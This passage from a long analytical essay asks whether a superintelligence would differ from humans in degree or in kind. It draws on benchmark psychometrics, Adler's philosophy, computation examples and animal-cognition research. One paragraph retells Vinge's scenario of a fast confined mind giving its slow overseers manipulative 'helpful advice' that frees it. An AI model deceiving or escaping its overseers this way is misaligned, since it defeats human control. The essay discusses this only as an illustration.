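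Leike and Hutter also show that no agent dominates any other if the comparison covers every computable environment. However foolish an agent is, we can describe an environment that rewards it forever, and gives its rival nothing, once the two make different choices. A human would beat system T in a world that rewarded only typically human mistakes. Hardly anyone would care about success in such a world, so dominance is still useful, but only for a list of tasks that somebody has chosen.

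### What "10,000 times smarter" could mean

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has predicted an AI 10,000 times smarter than humans. Even if everyone agreed that a machine was more intelligent than we are, it would be hard to say what "10,000 times smarter" meant.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like finishing places in a race. The runner in second place beat the runner in fourth, but wasn't twice as fast. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal steps are equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same increase as from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. "Twice as much" makes sense on a ratio scale, where zero means none, as with length or temperature in kelvins.

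Lewis argues that measures of AI capability are reliable only as rough orderings. Someone who gets six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but it would be absurd to say 50% better. An IQ of 150 doesn't mean 50% more intelligence than average, since testers set the average at 100 by convention and could have set it at zero. Epoch AI, a research organisation, originally gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 2.7 on its Capabilities Index for AI models. The score is now 150 because Epoch AI changed the scale.

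The size of each improvement is just as uncertain. Recent progress looks like a fairly straight line on Epoch AI's index, but it curves sharply upwards on a chart from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Lewis points out that if the METR chart measured capability directly, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be bigger than all the progress before it. Yudkowsky's line has the same problem, since its point is that one gap is much smaller than another.

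Some features of a machine have ratio scales. It could think 10,000 times as fast as a person, or store 10,000 times as much. Chess strength has a ratio scale too, on which doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of beating any given opponent. But the best chess programs never lose to humans any more, so on this scale they would count as infinitely better than we are. Lewis hesitates to accept this, because the programs win largely by never making a clear mistake, and there is more to being good at chess than that. Outside games, the odds of beating somebody are an even poorer measure of ability.

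### Whether AI abilities rise together

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument depends partly on how strongly different abilities are correlated, which is an empirical question. They say that a single scale loses a huge amount of information to the extent that the correlations are weak. If the correlations were strong, most reasonable ways of weighting the abilities would rank minds in nearly the same order, and the choice between Model X and Model Y would matter much less.

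In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a general factor, *g*, explains this. The correlations in humans are moderate. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance (how much people differ) in human test scores. Psychologists still disagree about whether *g* is a real capacity or just a summary of the correlations.

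Language models show the same pattern, often more strongly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models and found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Krakauer collected results for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, with many scores missing. Among the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, one factor accounted for 90% of the variance.

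These percentages overstate the case for a single scale. Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, so a sample that spans several years will show strong correlations, just as a sample of people would if it mixed five-year-olds with adults. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the 90% fell to 77%, which is still high. Companies also train their models on much the same text and aim for high scores on the same benchmarks, which could make scores rise together even if the underlying abilities were separate.

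Krakauer argues that the general factor has been weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so this is weak evidence. When Krakauer added models one by one to a growing sample, the share stayed above 90%, though such a sample would be slow to show a recent change.

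He also subtracted the general factor and found that the leftover scores had an average correlation of −0.24. This is little evidence that models trade one ability for another, because subtracting the common factor from five benchmarks that count almost equally would produce an average of about −0.25 anyway. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) gives a more specific example of a possible trade-off. One factor fitted its data well, but models that did better than expected on a test of common sense tended to do worse on a test of factual accuracy.

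The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes a single scale. It gives each model a capability and each of 39 benchmarks a difficulty, and predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the gap between the two. The predictions match the real scores very well. In a separate comparison of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was still 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and programming. Epoch AI also warns about comparing models released years apart.

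A further analysis of the data behind the index found that one factor explained about half the variance, which is within the human range. A much smaller second factor mostly separated Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were relatively good at long tasks on a computer and relatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics.

Epoch AI considers two explanations for the main factor in benchmark scores. Models may have a single deep ability, so that improving it improves everything. Or their abilities may be unrelated, and developers may work on all of them because customers want them all. The scores would look much the same either way. The Claude models are slight evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result. If that explanation is right, a future system could be far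 ahead of us in the areas its developers worked on and still behind us in others.

A general factor among language models ranks them against one another, not against humans. The models' scores could rise and fall together even if every model were worse than an average person at some task. Haznitrama and colleagues compared ten models with small groups of people on tests that psychologists use to measure specific mental abilities. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and has to avoid boxes already searched. Eleven people did this well from memory, and almost perfectly when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, but several scored close to zero on a harder version that showed the boxes as an image. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1 when the image came with text that added no new information.

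The people had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using the information available to them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's "strange intelligence" predicts this sort of difference, which exists alongside a strong general factor. When the researchers used text alone, the best models matched or beat the people on all three tests, so whether the models did better depended on the format.

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a more detailed kind of measurement in 2025. They rate how demanding each test question is on 18 scales, such as attention, reasoning and specialist knowledge, then work out the level of demand a model can handle on each scale. They tried this on 15 language models and 63 tasks. Each model gets a profile instead of a single score, and the profile helps predict which new questions it will answer correctly. If people took the same tests, we could compare their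 profiles with a machine's, one ability at a time. But the profiles would only cover abilities that somebody had thought to test, and a superintelligence might have others.

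## What makes a difference one of kind

A test score can show that a machine has more of some ability than a person. It is less useful when the person scores zero, because the person may lack the ability altogether or the test may have been too hard. Someone who gets nothing right on a university mathematics exam may still be able to add. To tell these cases apart, we need to know what a difference in kind is.

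### Rainbows, ice and mirrors

In the 1960s, the American philosopher Mortimer Adler gave a series of lectures on how humans differ from everything else on earth. In the first, *The continuity of nature, part 1* (Adler, 1966), he says that when two things differ only in degree, something in between is always possible. If one runway is 2,000 metres long and another is 3,000, an engineer could build one of 2,500. When two things differ in kind, one has a characteristic that the other totally lacks, and nothing can come in between. *Intellect* (Adler, 2020), a reprint of a piece he wrote about twenty years after the lectures, gives the example of a triangle, which has angles, and a circle, which has none.

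A difference in kind doesn't have to be large or important. Economos (1968) points out in *Identity and "The Difference"* that, by Adler's definition, a man with two arms differs in kind from a man with one. A jet and a snail, by contrast, differ in speed only by degree. So when people say that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants, they may mean only that it would be far ahead of us, which alone wouldn't make the difference one of kind.

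A difference in degree can look like a difference in kind when the intermediate cases are missing. Adler asks his audience to imagine a rainbow with black bands across parts of it. The remaining colours look separate, but without the bands each would shade into the next. He calls this an apparent difference in kind, and thinks Darwin saw species in the same way. The varieties that once connected two species died out, which left a gap between the survivors. The difference between humans and chimpanzees may look like one of kind partly because every species that came between them is extinct. This mistake is less likely with AI, because developers keep records of their earlier models.

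A superficial difference in kind is real, but it results from a difference in degree that crosses a threshold. Adler's example is water. We can walk on ice, swim in water and inhale steam, yet all three consist of the same molecules, which move differently at different temperatures. The word "superficial" is slightly unfortunate, because such differences can have serious consequences.

A difference in kind is radical when no underlying difference in degree explains it. One thing has something in its makeup that the other lacks, and no increase in what they share would supply it. Adler is reluctant to give an example because he is fairly confident that someone could find an underlying difference in degree in any he thought of. A mirror and a lamp come close. A lamp can light up a dark room because it has its own supply of energy, but a mirror can't, however much you polish it. The example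 fails if we change the temperature instead of the polish, since a steel mirror starts to glow at a little over 500 °C.

Whether a difference counts as radical depends on what we allow to vary. Economos similarly worried that differences in kind may depend on the model we use to describe things. For example, a single molecule has no temperature, unlike a gas, partly because physicists don't define temperature for single molecules. The distinction is still useful, as long as anyone who says that humans differ in kind from a superintelligence also says what they are holding fixed.

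Superficial differences in kind matter most for AI. A superintelligence could differ from us in kind even if developers built it just by adding more processors and more training, much as steam differs from water though it is only water with more heat. If some ability appears only above a certain level of memory or speed, a machine above that level will differ in kind from a person below it, even though the cause is purely quantitative. Adler writes in *Man and brute, part 1* that scientists who study human fossils explain our lead over the apes in this way. They think our brains passed a threshold of size and complexity that made new kinds of behaviour possible.

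Adler argued that human thought requires something non-physical, which would make our difference from other animals radical. He also proposed a test that could prove him wrong. In *The Difference of Man and the Difference It Makes* (Adler, 2007), the text of a 1967 lecture, he says that if a machine could converse so well that a questioner could only guess whether it was human, matter alone would be enough for conceptual thought, and the human difference would be superficial. He expected a decisive answer within 50 to 150 years. Chatbots can now discuss almost any subject in ordinary language, which is strong evidence that matter alone is enough. A machine's lead over us probably won't depend on anything non-physical either.

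### Counting to any number

In one example from computer science, the same gap can be one of degree or one of kind, depending on how we state the task. A machine reads a row of a's followed by a row of b's, and should accept the input only if there are equally many of each, however many there are. For example, it should accept *aabb* and reject *aaabb*. The machine has ten internal states, and its only memory is which state it is in. Each letter it reads either moves it to another state or leaves it in the same one.

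This machine can't do the job, whatever its design. If it reads only a's, a list of its states at the start and after each of the first ten letters has eleven entries. The machine has only ten states, so at least one must appear twice. If, for example, it is in the same state after four a's as after seven, it will give the same answer in both cases when four b's follow. The right answer is yes after four a's and no after seven, so it must get one of them wrong. Making the machine faster doesn't help, and a machine with a million states fails for the same reason, though it may take a longer input to make it fail.

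If the machine also has a counter with no upper limit, it can add one for each a, subtract one for each b, and output yes if the counter reaches zero exactly when the letters run out. This works for every n. The machine with the counter therefore differs in kind from every machine with a fixed number of states, because it can do something none of them can.

But suppose the machine will never be given more than 1,000 a's. A machine with 2,002 states can then get every case right without a counter. It needs 1,001 states to keep track of the a's, from none to 1,000, another 1,000 to count down the b's, and one for rows that have already gone wrong. If the limit is a million, it needs 2,000,002 states. Even that takes little memory, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible states. Eleven bits are enough for the lower limit and 21 for the higher one. So the difference between the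 machine that succeeds and the one that fails is one of kind only if the number of a's is unlimited. Under any fixed limit, the machine that succeeds simply has more memory, which is a difference of degree.

No real brain or computer has unlimited memory, so each has a ceiling. One person who answered DragonGod objected on these grounds that nothing finite can be universal. That is strictly true, but a person who has learned to count, unlike the ten-state machine, knows how to get from any number to the next and can store the number on paper. When the paper runs out, the person needs more paper but doesn't need to learn anything new about counting. If humans are universal learners, it must be in the sense that only supplies such as paper limit what they can do.

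### What counts as help

Most people can't multiply two ten-digit numbers in their heads, but can do it easily with pen and paper. So it means little to say that something is beyond human reach unless we also say how much help people would get. There are at least five levels:

- alone, with nothing but what they can hold in their heads
- with pen and paper, or other ways of storing and arranging information
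- with a whole civilization and centuries to work in
- with a teacher who already understands the matter better than any human does
- with an altered brain

Outside help works through abilities that people already have, whereas an altered brain might have new ones. Paper makes up for a poor memory. A civilization provides the time and the many different minds needed to build an airliner. A superior teacher can keep people from searching in the wrong places, and could explain in an afternoon what might otherwise take them another three centuries to find.

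Help doesn't count if it does the work for the person, as when someone builds an AI and asks it for the answer. In a later post, DragonGod excluded solutions that depended on first developing a human-level AI. Help from a teacher needs a similar restriction. A pupil who can answer only with the teacher's prompting hasn't learned the material, so the test should be whether the pupil can deal with new cases after the teacher has left. Simple tools are less of a problem, since someone who knows what division is for and how to do it loses little by using a calculator.

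It's also hard to say where teaching ends and altering a brain begins, since all learning changes the brain physically. But a teacher relies on the pupil's existing ability to learn, while a surgeon or engineer could in principle replace that ability with a different one. Doubling the number of items someone can hold in mind would be a borderline case, because the person might feel much the same afterwards and yet be able to grasp things that no amount of teaching could have explained to them before.

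### Discovering, following, checking and using

People can also relate to the same result in different ways. Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than one that multiply to give 8,051. The slow method is to try dividing by the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on), which succeeds on the twenty-third attempt, at 83. A quicker method is to notice that 8,051 is 90² minus 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or 83 × 97. A person who uses either method has discovered the answer.

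Someone who would never have thought of the quicker method may still understand why it works once a friend explains it. Someone who can't understand it can still check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. And if 8397 is the combination of a safe, a burglar can use it to open the safe without knowing that the number has anything to do with multiplication.

People and machines often have one of these abilities without another. Students follow calculus proofs that hardly any of them could have discovered. A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof written in the programming language Lean without grasping what the proof is about. People took aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists worked out how it relieves pain. Checking an argument can also be harder than following it. It may take ten minutes to follow an argument about what would have happened if Napoleon had won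 at Waterloo, but nobody has a reliable way of checking it.

Anyone who claims that something is inaccessible to humans needs to specify whether they mean that humans can't discover it, use it, check it or follow it. Discovery is too demanding a test, since there may be simple ideas that anyone could understand but nobody will ever think of. Use is too easy a test, since a cat can use central heating. Even checking can be done by rote, as Bostrom's poodles would do it. DragonGod's question is about following, because it concerns thoughts that no human could understand.

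A thought is inaccessible in kind to humans if none of the first four levels of help would ever let anyone follow it, and a skill is inaccessible in kind if none of them would let anyone perform it. This standard is very strict, so a theorem that would take people ten thousand years to understand does not meet it, even if they will never have that long.

### A hundred steps without a mistake

Differences in degree can still decide what people achieve. Suppose a plan has n steps, one mistake ruins it, and each step independently has a chance p of a mistake. The chance of completing the plan is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The table extends the example from the replies to DragonGod by varying the error rate and the number of steps.

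| Chance of a mistake at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.000001% | 99.99999% | 99.9999% | 99.999% |

Someone with a 5% error rate per step has about an even chance of completing 13 steps without a mistake. With an error rate of 0.000001%, they would have the same chance of completing about 69 million. An observer who saw only the finished plans might well conclude that the better planner had a faculty the other lacked.

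But the worse planner could go over the work again. If a second look also misses 5% of mistakes, only 0.25% of steps will still be wrong, and the chance of getting through 100 steps rises from 0.6% to about 78%. A third look raises it to nearly 99%. Seven looks at each step would bring the person's error rate below the machine's. This assumes that the looks are independent, which is optimistic, because people tend to misread the same line in the same way. Having colleagues with different habits check the work would help. So the gap is one of degree, though closing it could take a lot of rechecking.

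Speed can have the same effect. Imagine a puzzle made up of yes-or-no choices, which you can solve only by trying every combination. With 20 choices there are about a million combinations, so a person who tries one every second will finish in 12 days. With 50 choices the person would need about 36 million years, which makes the puzzle impossible in practice, but a machine a billion times as fast would finish in 13 days.

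But a puzzle with 80 choices would take the machine about 38 million years. Each choice doubles the work, so its enormous speed advantage lets it handle only 30 extra choices. DragonGod expected many useful problems to be like this, and was therefore pessimistic about how much a superintelligence would gain from being faster. A superintelligence could gain far more from a method that avoided checking most of the combinations. People might be able to learn such a method and use it too.

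### Five variables at once

Patience seems less likely to overcome some other limits. A problem may require people to consider several things at once, because taking them one at a time gives the wrong answer. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), the psychologist Graeme Halford and three colleagues tried to measure how many things people can consider at once.

The participants were 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced with this type of data. They saw bar graphs of made-up results about everyday topics and had to complete partial descriptions to match the graphs. One topic was cakes. People might, for example, prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and have a stronger preference when the cake is carrot than when it is chocolate. That would be a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on the flavour. If the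 difference between the flavours also depended on whether the cakes had icing, it would be a three-way interaction. Each variable had two possible values, so every extra variable doubled the number of bars, from 8 for a three-way interaction to 32 for a five-way one.

The researchers chose interactions because they are hard to break into smaller problems. Anyone who ignores the icing will get the flavours wrong. They also tried to make sure the harder problems weren't simply longer. For example, they compared one three-way problem with a pair of two-way problems that had the same total number of bars and about as much text.

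Accuracy and speed fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. On the five-way interaction, participants did no better than chance. *How Much Can Your Mind Keep Track Of?* (2005), a press article about the study, reports that they also became less confident as the problems grew more complex. One comment on the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most that people can process together.

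Halford drew a more dramatic conclusion in the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), saying that if the world had five dimensions, "we would not be able to understand it". This goes too far, because mathematicians regularly prove theorems about five-dimensional spaces by writing five coordinates for each point and doing algebra. They may be unable to picture such a space, but they understand a good deal about it.

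Pen and paper would help with the cakes too. To work out a five-way interaction from 32 bars, a person could measure the bars, group them into 16 pairs and subtract one bar from the other in each pair. They could then pair up the 16 differences and subtract again to get eight, and continue until one number is left. Its sign gives the direction of the interaction, and zero means there is none. The procedure takes 31 subtractions, each involving only two numbers. A patient twelve-year-old could do it, though perhaps without being able to explain what the final number meant.

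People also cope by grouping things together. The press article gives the example of a baker who treats "cream butter, sugar and egg together" as a single step. Expertise probably consists largely of such groups, which is why the researchers needed unfamiliar problems. But *Relational knowledge*, a review by Halford, Wilson and Phillips of research on how people reason about relations, notes that grouping makes some of the relations inaccessible. Someone who combines distance and time into speed has one thing to think about instead of two, but can't tell from the speed alone whether a journey took ten minutes or ten hours. To recover that information, the person has to split the group up again, which brings back the original limit.

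Grouping and note-taking may help people more with following an idea than with discovering it. *Draft/WIP*, an online note about working memory and intellectual progress, hypothesizes that people can create a new concept only if they can hold all its parts in mind at once. Whiteboards extend this limit somewhat, but if a limit remains, some concepts will be too complex for even the best people in a field to invent. If the hypothesis is right, an AI with a larger working memory could discover ideas that humans never would, but humans might still follow them once the AI had grouped their parts suitably.

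The experiment found a limit on a skill. Taking in a five-way interaction at a glance may well be inaccessible in kind to humans, since working on paper lets them avoid doing so but doesn't give them the ability. No fact about the cakes is inaccessible to them as a result. In Adler's terms, a machine that could take in five or fifty variables at a glance would have a superficial difference in kind from us, because it would have crossed a threshold only by having more of the same sort of memory.

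### The fast dog

Vinge imagines a dog whose mind runs at very high speed, an obvious case where quantity seems to add nothing. He uses it to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that thinks faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would be more than that. He adds that the result might be different if somebody first "cleverly rewired" the dog's mind and then sped it up. So he thinks the dog's limit could be overcome only by altering its brain.

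The ten-state machine shows how this is possible. Running it a million times as fast only makes it reach the same mistakes sooner, because it has nowhere to keep the count. A dog may also lack something it would need to benefit from extra time. For instance, it can't write down what it worked out last year, and it might not be able to use the notes if it could.

Vinge's thought experiment isn't entirely fair to the dog, which gets a thousand years but apparently no books or teachers. A human who grew up without language and then spent a thousand years alone might not produce many insights either. To show that dogs and humans differ in kind, we would have to give both the same help and find that only the human benefited. People have trained dogs for centuries and none has learned algebra, so Vinge is very probably right about dogs.

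It is much less clear what his example implies about us. A dog that can't use extra time is evidence that some minds have limits that more time doesn't remove. Humans do use extra time, and have invented ways of using more of it, such as writing and universities. That is some reason to think we are better placed than the dog, but we may still lack something.

### Whether the distinction matters

None of this answers the objection in the replies to DragonGod that a lead in quantity can be dangerous enough. For example, someone who gets a patent first keeps it, even if a rival would have had the same idea a week later.

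In Vinge's example of how far speed alone might go, your masters have confined you to your house with limited access to the outside world, and they think a million times more slowly than you do. For every year you spend planning, they experience about half a minute. Vinge thinks that within a few years of your own time, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. You wouldn't need any thought your masters couldn't understand, because they would never have time to understand one before you had moved on to the next.

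The objection holds for conflict, and more generally for anything with a deadline. If engineers have a week to decide whether to trust an AI's design for a dam, it hardly matters whether they would need four hundred years to follow the reasoning or could never follow it at all. Either way, they have to rely on checking what they can.

When there is no deadline, the distinction determines what would help humans understand a superintelligence. If humans are behind only in degree, it makes sense to train more people, ask the superintelligence to explain itself more slowly, or postpone a decision until somebody understands it. If some of its thoughts are inaccessible in kind, those measures won't make them understandable, however long people wait. People could still check some of the results and use them, but anyone who wanted to understand the thoughts would have to consider changing the human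 brain, which is a much more serious proposal than more study.

Adler thought the distinction also mattered morally. He argued that if humans differ from other animals only in degree, there is no principled reason why a superior group of people shouldn't treat an inferior group as people now treat animals. He imagined an elite of scientists and technologists deciding, in an overcrowded world, to exterminate the lower half of humanity, and asked what would be wrong with that in principle. If a superintelligence took the place of the elite, the argument would apply to all humans.

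Adler believed that humans may treat animals as things because humans are superior to them in kind. The same reasoning would allow a machine superior in kind to us to treat humans as things, so a difference in kind would not make us any safer. It would be better to reject the assumption that superiority, in degree or in kind, gives anyone such a right, because people can still suffer and make plans when something more intelligent exists.

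Another possibility is that moral status depends on a threshold. Adler discusses John Lilly, who tried to talk with dolphins in the 1960s and predicted that if they could converse as well as any normal human, some people would insist on treating them as humans, with medical and legal protection. If being a person requires only reaching some such threshold, humans have already reached it, and a machine that goes far beyond it doesn't change their status. Someone could still argue that there is a second, equally important threshold above us, in which case it would matter whether the machine had crossed it.

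Vinge mentions a rule from the mathematician I. J. Good that would apply in either case: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge finds it a wonderful idea, but says most of his friends don't believe in it because it is so hard to explain what the superior party would gain from it.

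## What research on animal minds shows

Anyone who says humans would be to a superintelligence as chimpanzees are to humans assumes we know how chimpanzees and humans differ. Researchers have disagreed about this for more than 150 years. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, however great, is "one of degree and not of kind". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts him with Descartes, who thought reason made humans unique.

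Darwin had good reason to expect continuity between animal and human minds, because evolution usually works by small steps. But small steps can lead to a difference in kind once they cross a threshold. To find out whether that happened to human minds, we have to look at what animals can do.

### The ladder of species

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists gave the same learning task to several species and arranged the results in a series, such as fish, rat, cat, monkey and human. In 1969, William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected that this treated evolution as a ladder, an idea Kelly also rejects. Monkeys didn't descend from rats, so the difference between their scores doesn't show how intelligence grew on the way to monkeys. To learn that, researchers would have to compare species by their places on the family tree. If humans can do something that chimpanzees can't, our ancestors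 may have gained the ability or theirs may have lost it. Checking whether gorillas and orangutans have it helps show which happened.

This criticism persuaded many psychologists to stop ranking species on a ladder. It doesn't imply that all species are equally intelligent, but in the 1980s the psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that all non-human vertebrates are. A goldfish and a chimpanzee perform very differently in experiments, but they also differ in what they can see, how they can move and which rewards they care about. Macphail thought that researchers should rule out all such explanations before concluding that one animal was cleverer. He made an exception for humans because of language, so in his view chimpanzees are no closer to us in intelligence than goldfish are.

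Hardly anyone believes that all species are equally intelligent, but the idea is difficult to refute, because someone can always suggest another reason why an animal did badly on a test. The best reply is that the differences are large and appear in many tasks. Cantlon and Piantadosi's 2024 review, *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, describes a test in which an animal finds food under whichever of three wooden objects is the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to get 90% right and monkeys took 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 200 trials, and six-year-olds about 100. Cats may not have been interested in the objects, but lack of interest is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

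### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's mistake* (2008), Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argue that Darwin was right about evolution but wrong about the mind. They accept that animals learn a great deal about relations they can perceive, such as one thing being above another or two shapes looking alike. But they think only humans can reason systematically about relations between relations, regardless of what the things look like.

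Even preschool children can see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. Birds and dogs look different, and so do their homes, but in both cases one thing lives in the other. Penn and colleagues think this ability to see that things play the same role lies behind much of what is special about humans, including grammar, logic and explaining events by causes that nobody can see, such as gravity or another person's beliefs.

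The standard test is the relational matching task. The experimenter shows an animal a sample pair of objects, then two more pairs to choose from. If the sample is AA, the choices might be BB and CD. The right answer is BB, because its two objects match each other, as they do in the sample. If the sample is EF, the right answer is GH rather than JJ. No object from the sample appears among the choices, so the animal can't succeed by looking for the same object again. It seems to need the idea that A is to A as B is to B.

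Several apes have passed tests that require matching pairs of objects by whether the objects in each pair are the same or different. They include chimpanzees with some experience of symbols, and three orangutans and a gorilla with no such training. Baboons and pigeons passed versions in which each display had many items, all alike or all different.

Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass without thinking about relations between relations. It could judge how varied the sample is and choose the display with a similar amount of variety. One measure of variety is entropy, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify an icon picked at random from the display. Sixteen identical icons have an entropy of 0, because no questions are needed. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of 4, since each question can halve the possibilities. Two different icons have an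 entropy of only 1.

An experiment with two baboons and two people supports this explanation. All four learned the task with 16 icons in each display. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people did about as well as before. The baboons still succeeded when the two icons were the same, but did no better than chance when they were different. That makes sense if the baboons were judging variety. A "same" sample has an entropy of 0 whatever its size, but cutting a "different" sample from 16 icons to two lowers its entropy from 4 to 1, which is harder to tell from 0.

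Other baboons first learned to judge whether two objects looked the same, and separately learned to sort objects into food and non-food. They then needed an average of 14,576 more trials before they could reliably treat two foods, or two non-foods, as "the same". An animal that understood sameness in general would have needed far fewer.

The best evidence that an animal can reason by analogy comes from a single chimpanzee, Sarah, who in 1981 seemed to judge correctly that a padlock is to a key as a tin can is to a tin opener. She also completed analogies between shapes. Later tests suggested that she solved the shape analogies by counting how many features changed, so she treated a change of colour and shape as the same as a change of size and filling. Nobody has repeated the padlock result, and Penn and colleagues consider it weak evidence.

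It is not obvious whether Penn and colleagues are describing a difference of degree or of kind. They write that humans and animals differ in the degree to which they approximate a system that handles symbols by rules, as a computer program does. But they also write that *only* humans have the processes needed to reinterpret what they perceive in this way. By Adler's definition, that is a difference in kind. It could still have arisen gradually, and they expect that it did.

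They find a simpler explanation for each success by an animal, but people use simple methods too, which weakens their argument. Variety also affects human judgments of sameness, though most people still distinguish sharply between no variety and a little. In experiments on analogy, adults often miss a useful similarity between two problems because the problems look different. We should compare apes with what humans actually do, which may be less logical than the theory suggests.

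### Symbols, training and working memory

Researchers who replied in the same journal agreed that humans are unusually good with relations but disagreed about why. Some attributed this ability mainly to symbols. Of five chimpanzees in one relational matching experiment, the four that had earlier learned symbols passed and the fifth failed. Three-year-old children usually guess on the same task, but do much better when they hear a word such as "double" for a matching pair. On this view, humans may begin with only a modest advantage in learning, which language and schooling then make enormous.

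Symbols can't be strictly necessary, because the orangutans and the gorilla managed without them. Crows and their relatives can also pass simple relational matching tests. It is harder to know how far people could get without symbols, because nearly every human child grows up among them and it would be unethical to raise one without them. Penn and colleagues quote two psychologists who imagine a child magically kept alive alone on a desert island. The psychologists think its mental skills as an adult "would not differ very much" from those of other great apes, but Penn and colleagues disagree.

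Edward Wasserman, who had run some of the experiments with pigeons and baboons, stressed development and learning. An adult human arrives at the laboratory after decades of practice with abstract problems, while a pigeon may have had a few months. The comparison would be fairer if both had similar experience.

Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a study in which researchers taught a child and a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, to use a keyboard of symbols from the age of three months. The researchers tested both for nine months when they were about two years old. The child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood more than he could produce, and could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water". The two had similar experience of language, but it helped the child far more.

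Another reply to Penn and colleagues suggested that the missing link is working memory, the ability to hold items in mind while using them. To understand "larger than", a mind must have one slot for the larger thing and one for the smaller, and be able to put new things in each. The reply proposed a test in which an animal sees food go into the upper of two boxes, and the experimenter then moves both boxes somewhere else. The animal can find the food only if it has linked the food to "upper".

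In 2008 the anthropologist Dwight Read estimated that a chimpanzee can hold two items in working memory, give or take one, compared with about seven for a human. More recent estimates for humans are nearer four. Read relied partly on how chimpanzees crack nuts. They have to coordinate a nut, a stone to hit it with and a flat surface to put it on, and some never learn. If the task requires holding three items in mind at once, an animal that can hold only two will fail.

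Read's estimate describes a difference of degree with a threshold, since holding one more item in memory could decide whether an animal can crack nuts at all. But nut-cracking is an indirect measure of memory because it also takes strength, coordination and practice. Lind and Jon-And (2025), in *Sequences and animal intelligence*, mention observations of wild chimpanzees that took nearly four years to combine the five basic actions. An animal that never learned might have lacked the memory, or it might not have had enough nuts to practise on.

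### More room for information

Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute humans' cognitive lead over other primates to a general increase in information capacity, meaning how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They think most theories of human uniqueness are wrong to credit a single special ability, such as grammar, social reasoning or relational reasoning. Humans are also better than other primates at simple tasks that need none of these abilities, such as remembering pictures.

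Humans and other primates differ greatly in memory. People can learn more than 2,500 new pictures in five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000. In a game where players turn over cards to find matching pairs, humans can keep track of 12 cards, but chimpanzees and macaques struggle with four. Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest this is mainly because humans have more nerve cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a result of the cells forming for longer before birth. That would be a change in quantity, which would be easier for evolution to produce than a new mental organ.

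Some researchers argue that a change in quantity can lead to a new kind of thinking. To notice that ABAB repeats AB, a learner has to take in all four items, because AB and ABA don't yet show the repetition. An animal that can hold only three items in mind would have to memorise what it saw, and couldn't apply the pattern to CDCD.

A computer model that looks for the shortest program to produce a given sequence illustrates the point more generally. A short program can produce *abbabbabb* by repeating *abb* three times. But the shortest program for a very short sequence is usually no shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner can do no better than memorise it. The model began to find rules once it could use more than four or five items. Similarly, the machine in the last section that compared rows of a's and b's got further cases right only when it had more memory.

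Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a threshold at which "differences in degree yield differences in kind". In Adler's terms, a human differs from a chimpanzee as steam differs from water, in a superficial but perhaps very important way.

The ABAB example is less decisive than it looks. An animal that can hold three items in memory could notice, as a long sequence went by, that each item matched the one two places before it, without ever needing to hold four at once. Following a pattern can take much less memory than discovering it, and the theory is mainly about discovery.

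A more serious problem is that information capacity is hard to measure. If researchers judge an animal's capacity by the tasks it fails, they can't use its capacity to explain the failures. Cantlon and Piantadosi recognise the difficulty and call for experiments that test directly whether capacity is the cause. Until somebody does them, the theory is a plausible but unproven account of why so many human advantages appear together.

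### Remembering what came first

Lind and Jon-And propose that animals have trouble remembering the order in which things happened, and that this prevented them from evolving language and human-like thought. An animal that remembers which words it heard but not their order can't tell "flesh flies gather" from "flesh gather flies", though a person knows at once that they mean different things.

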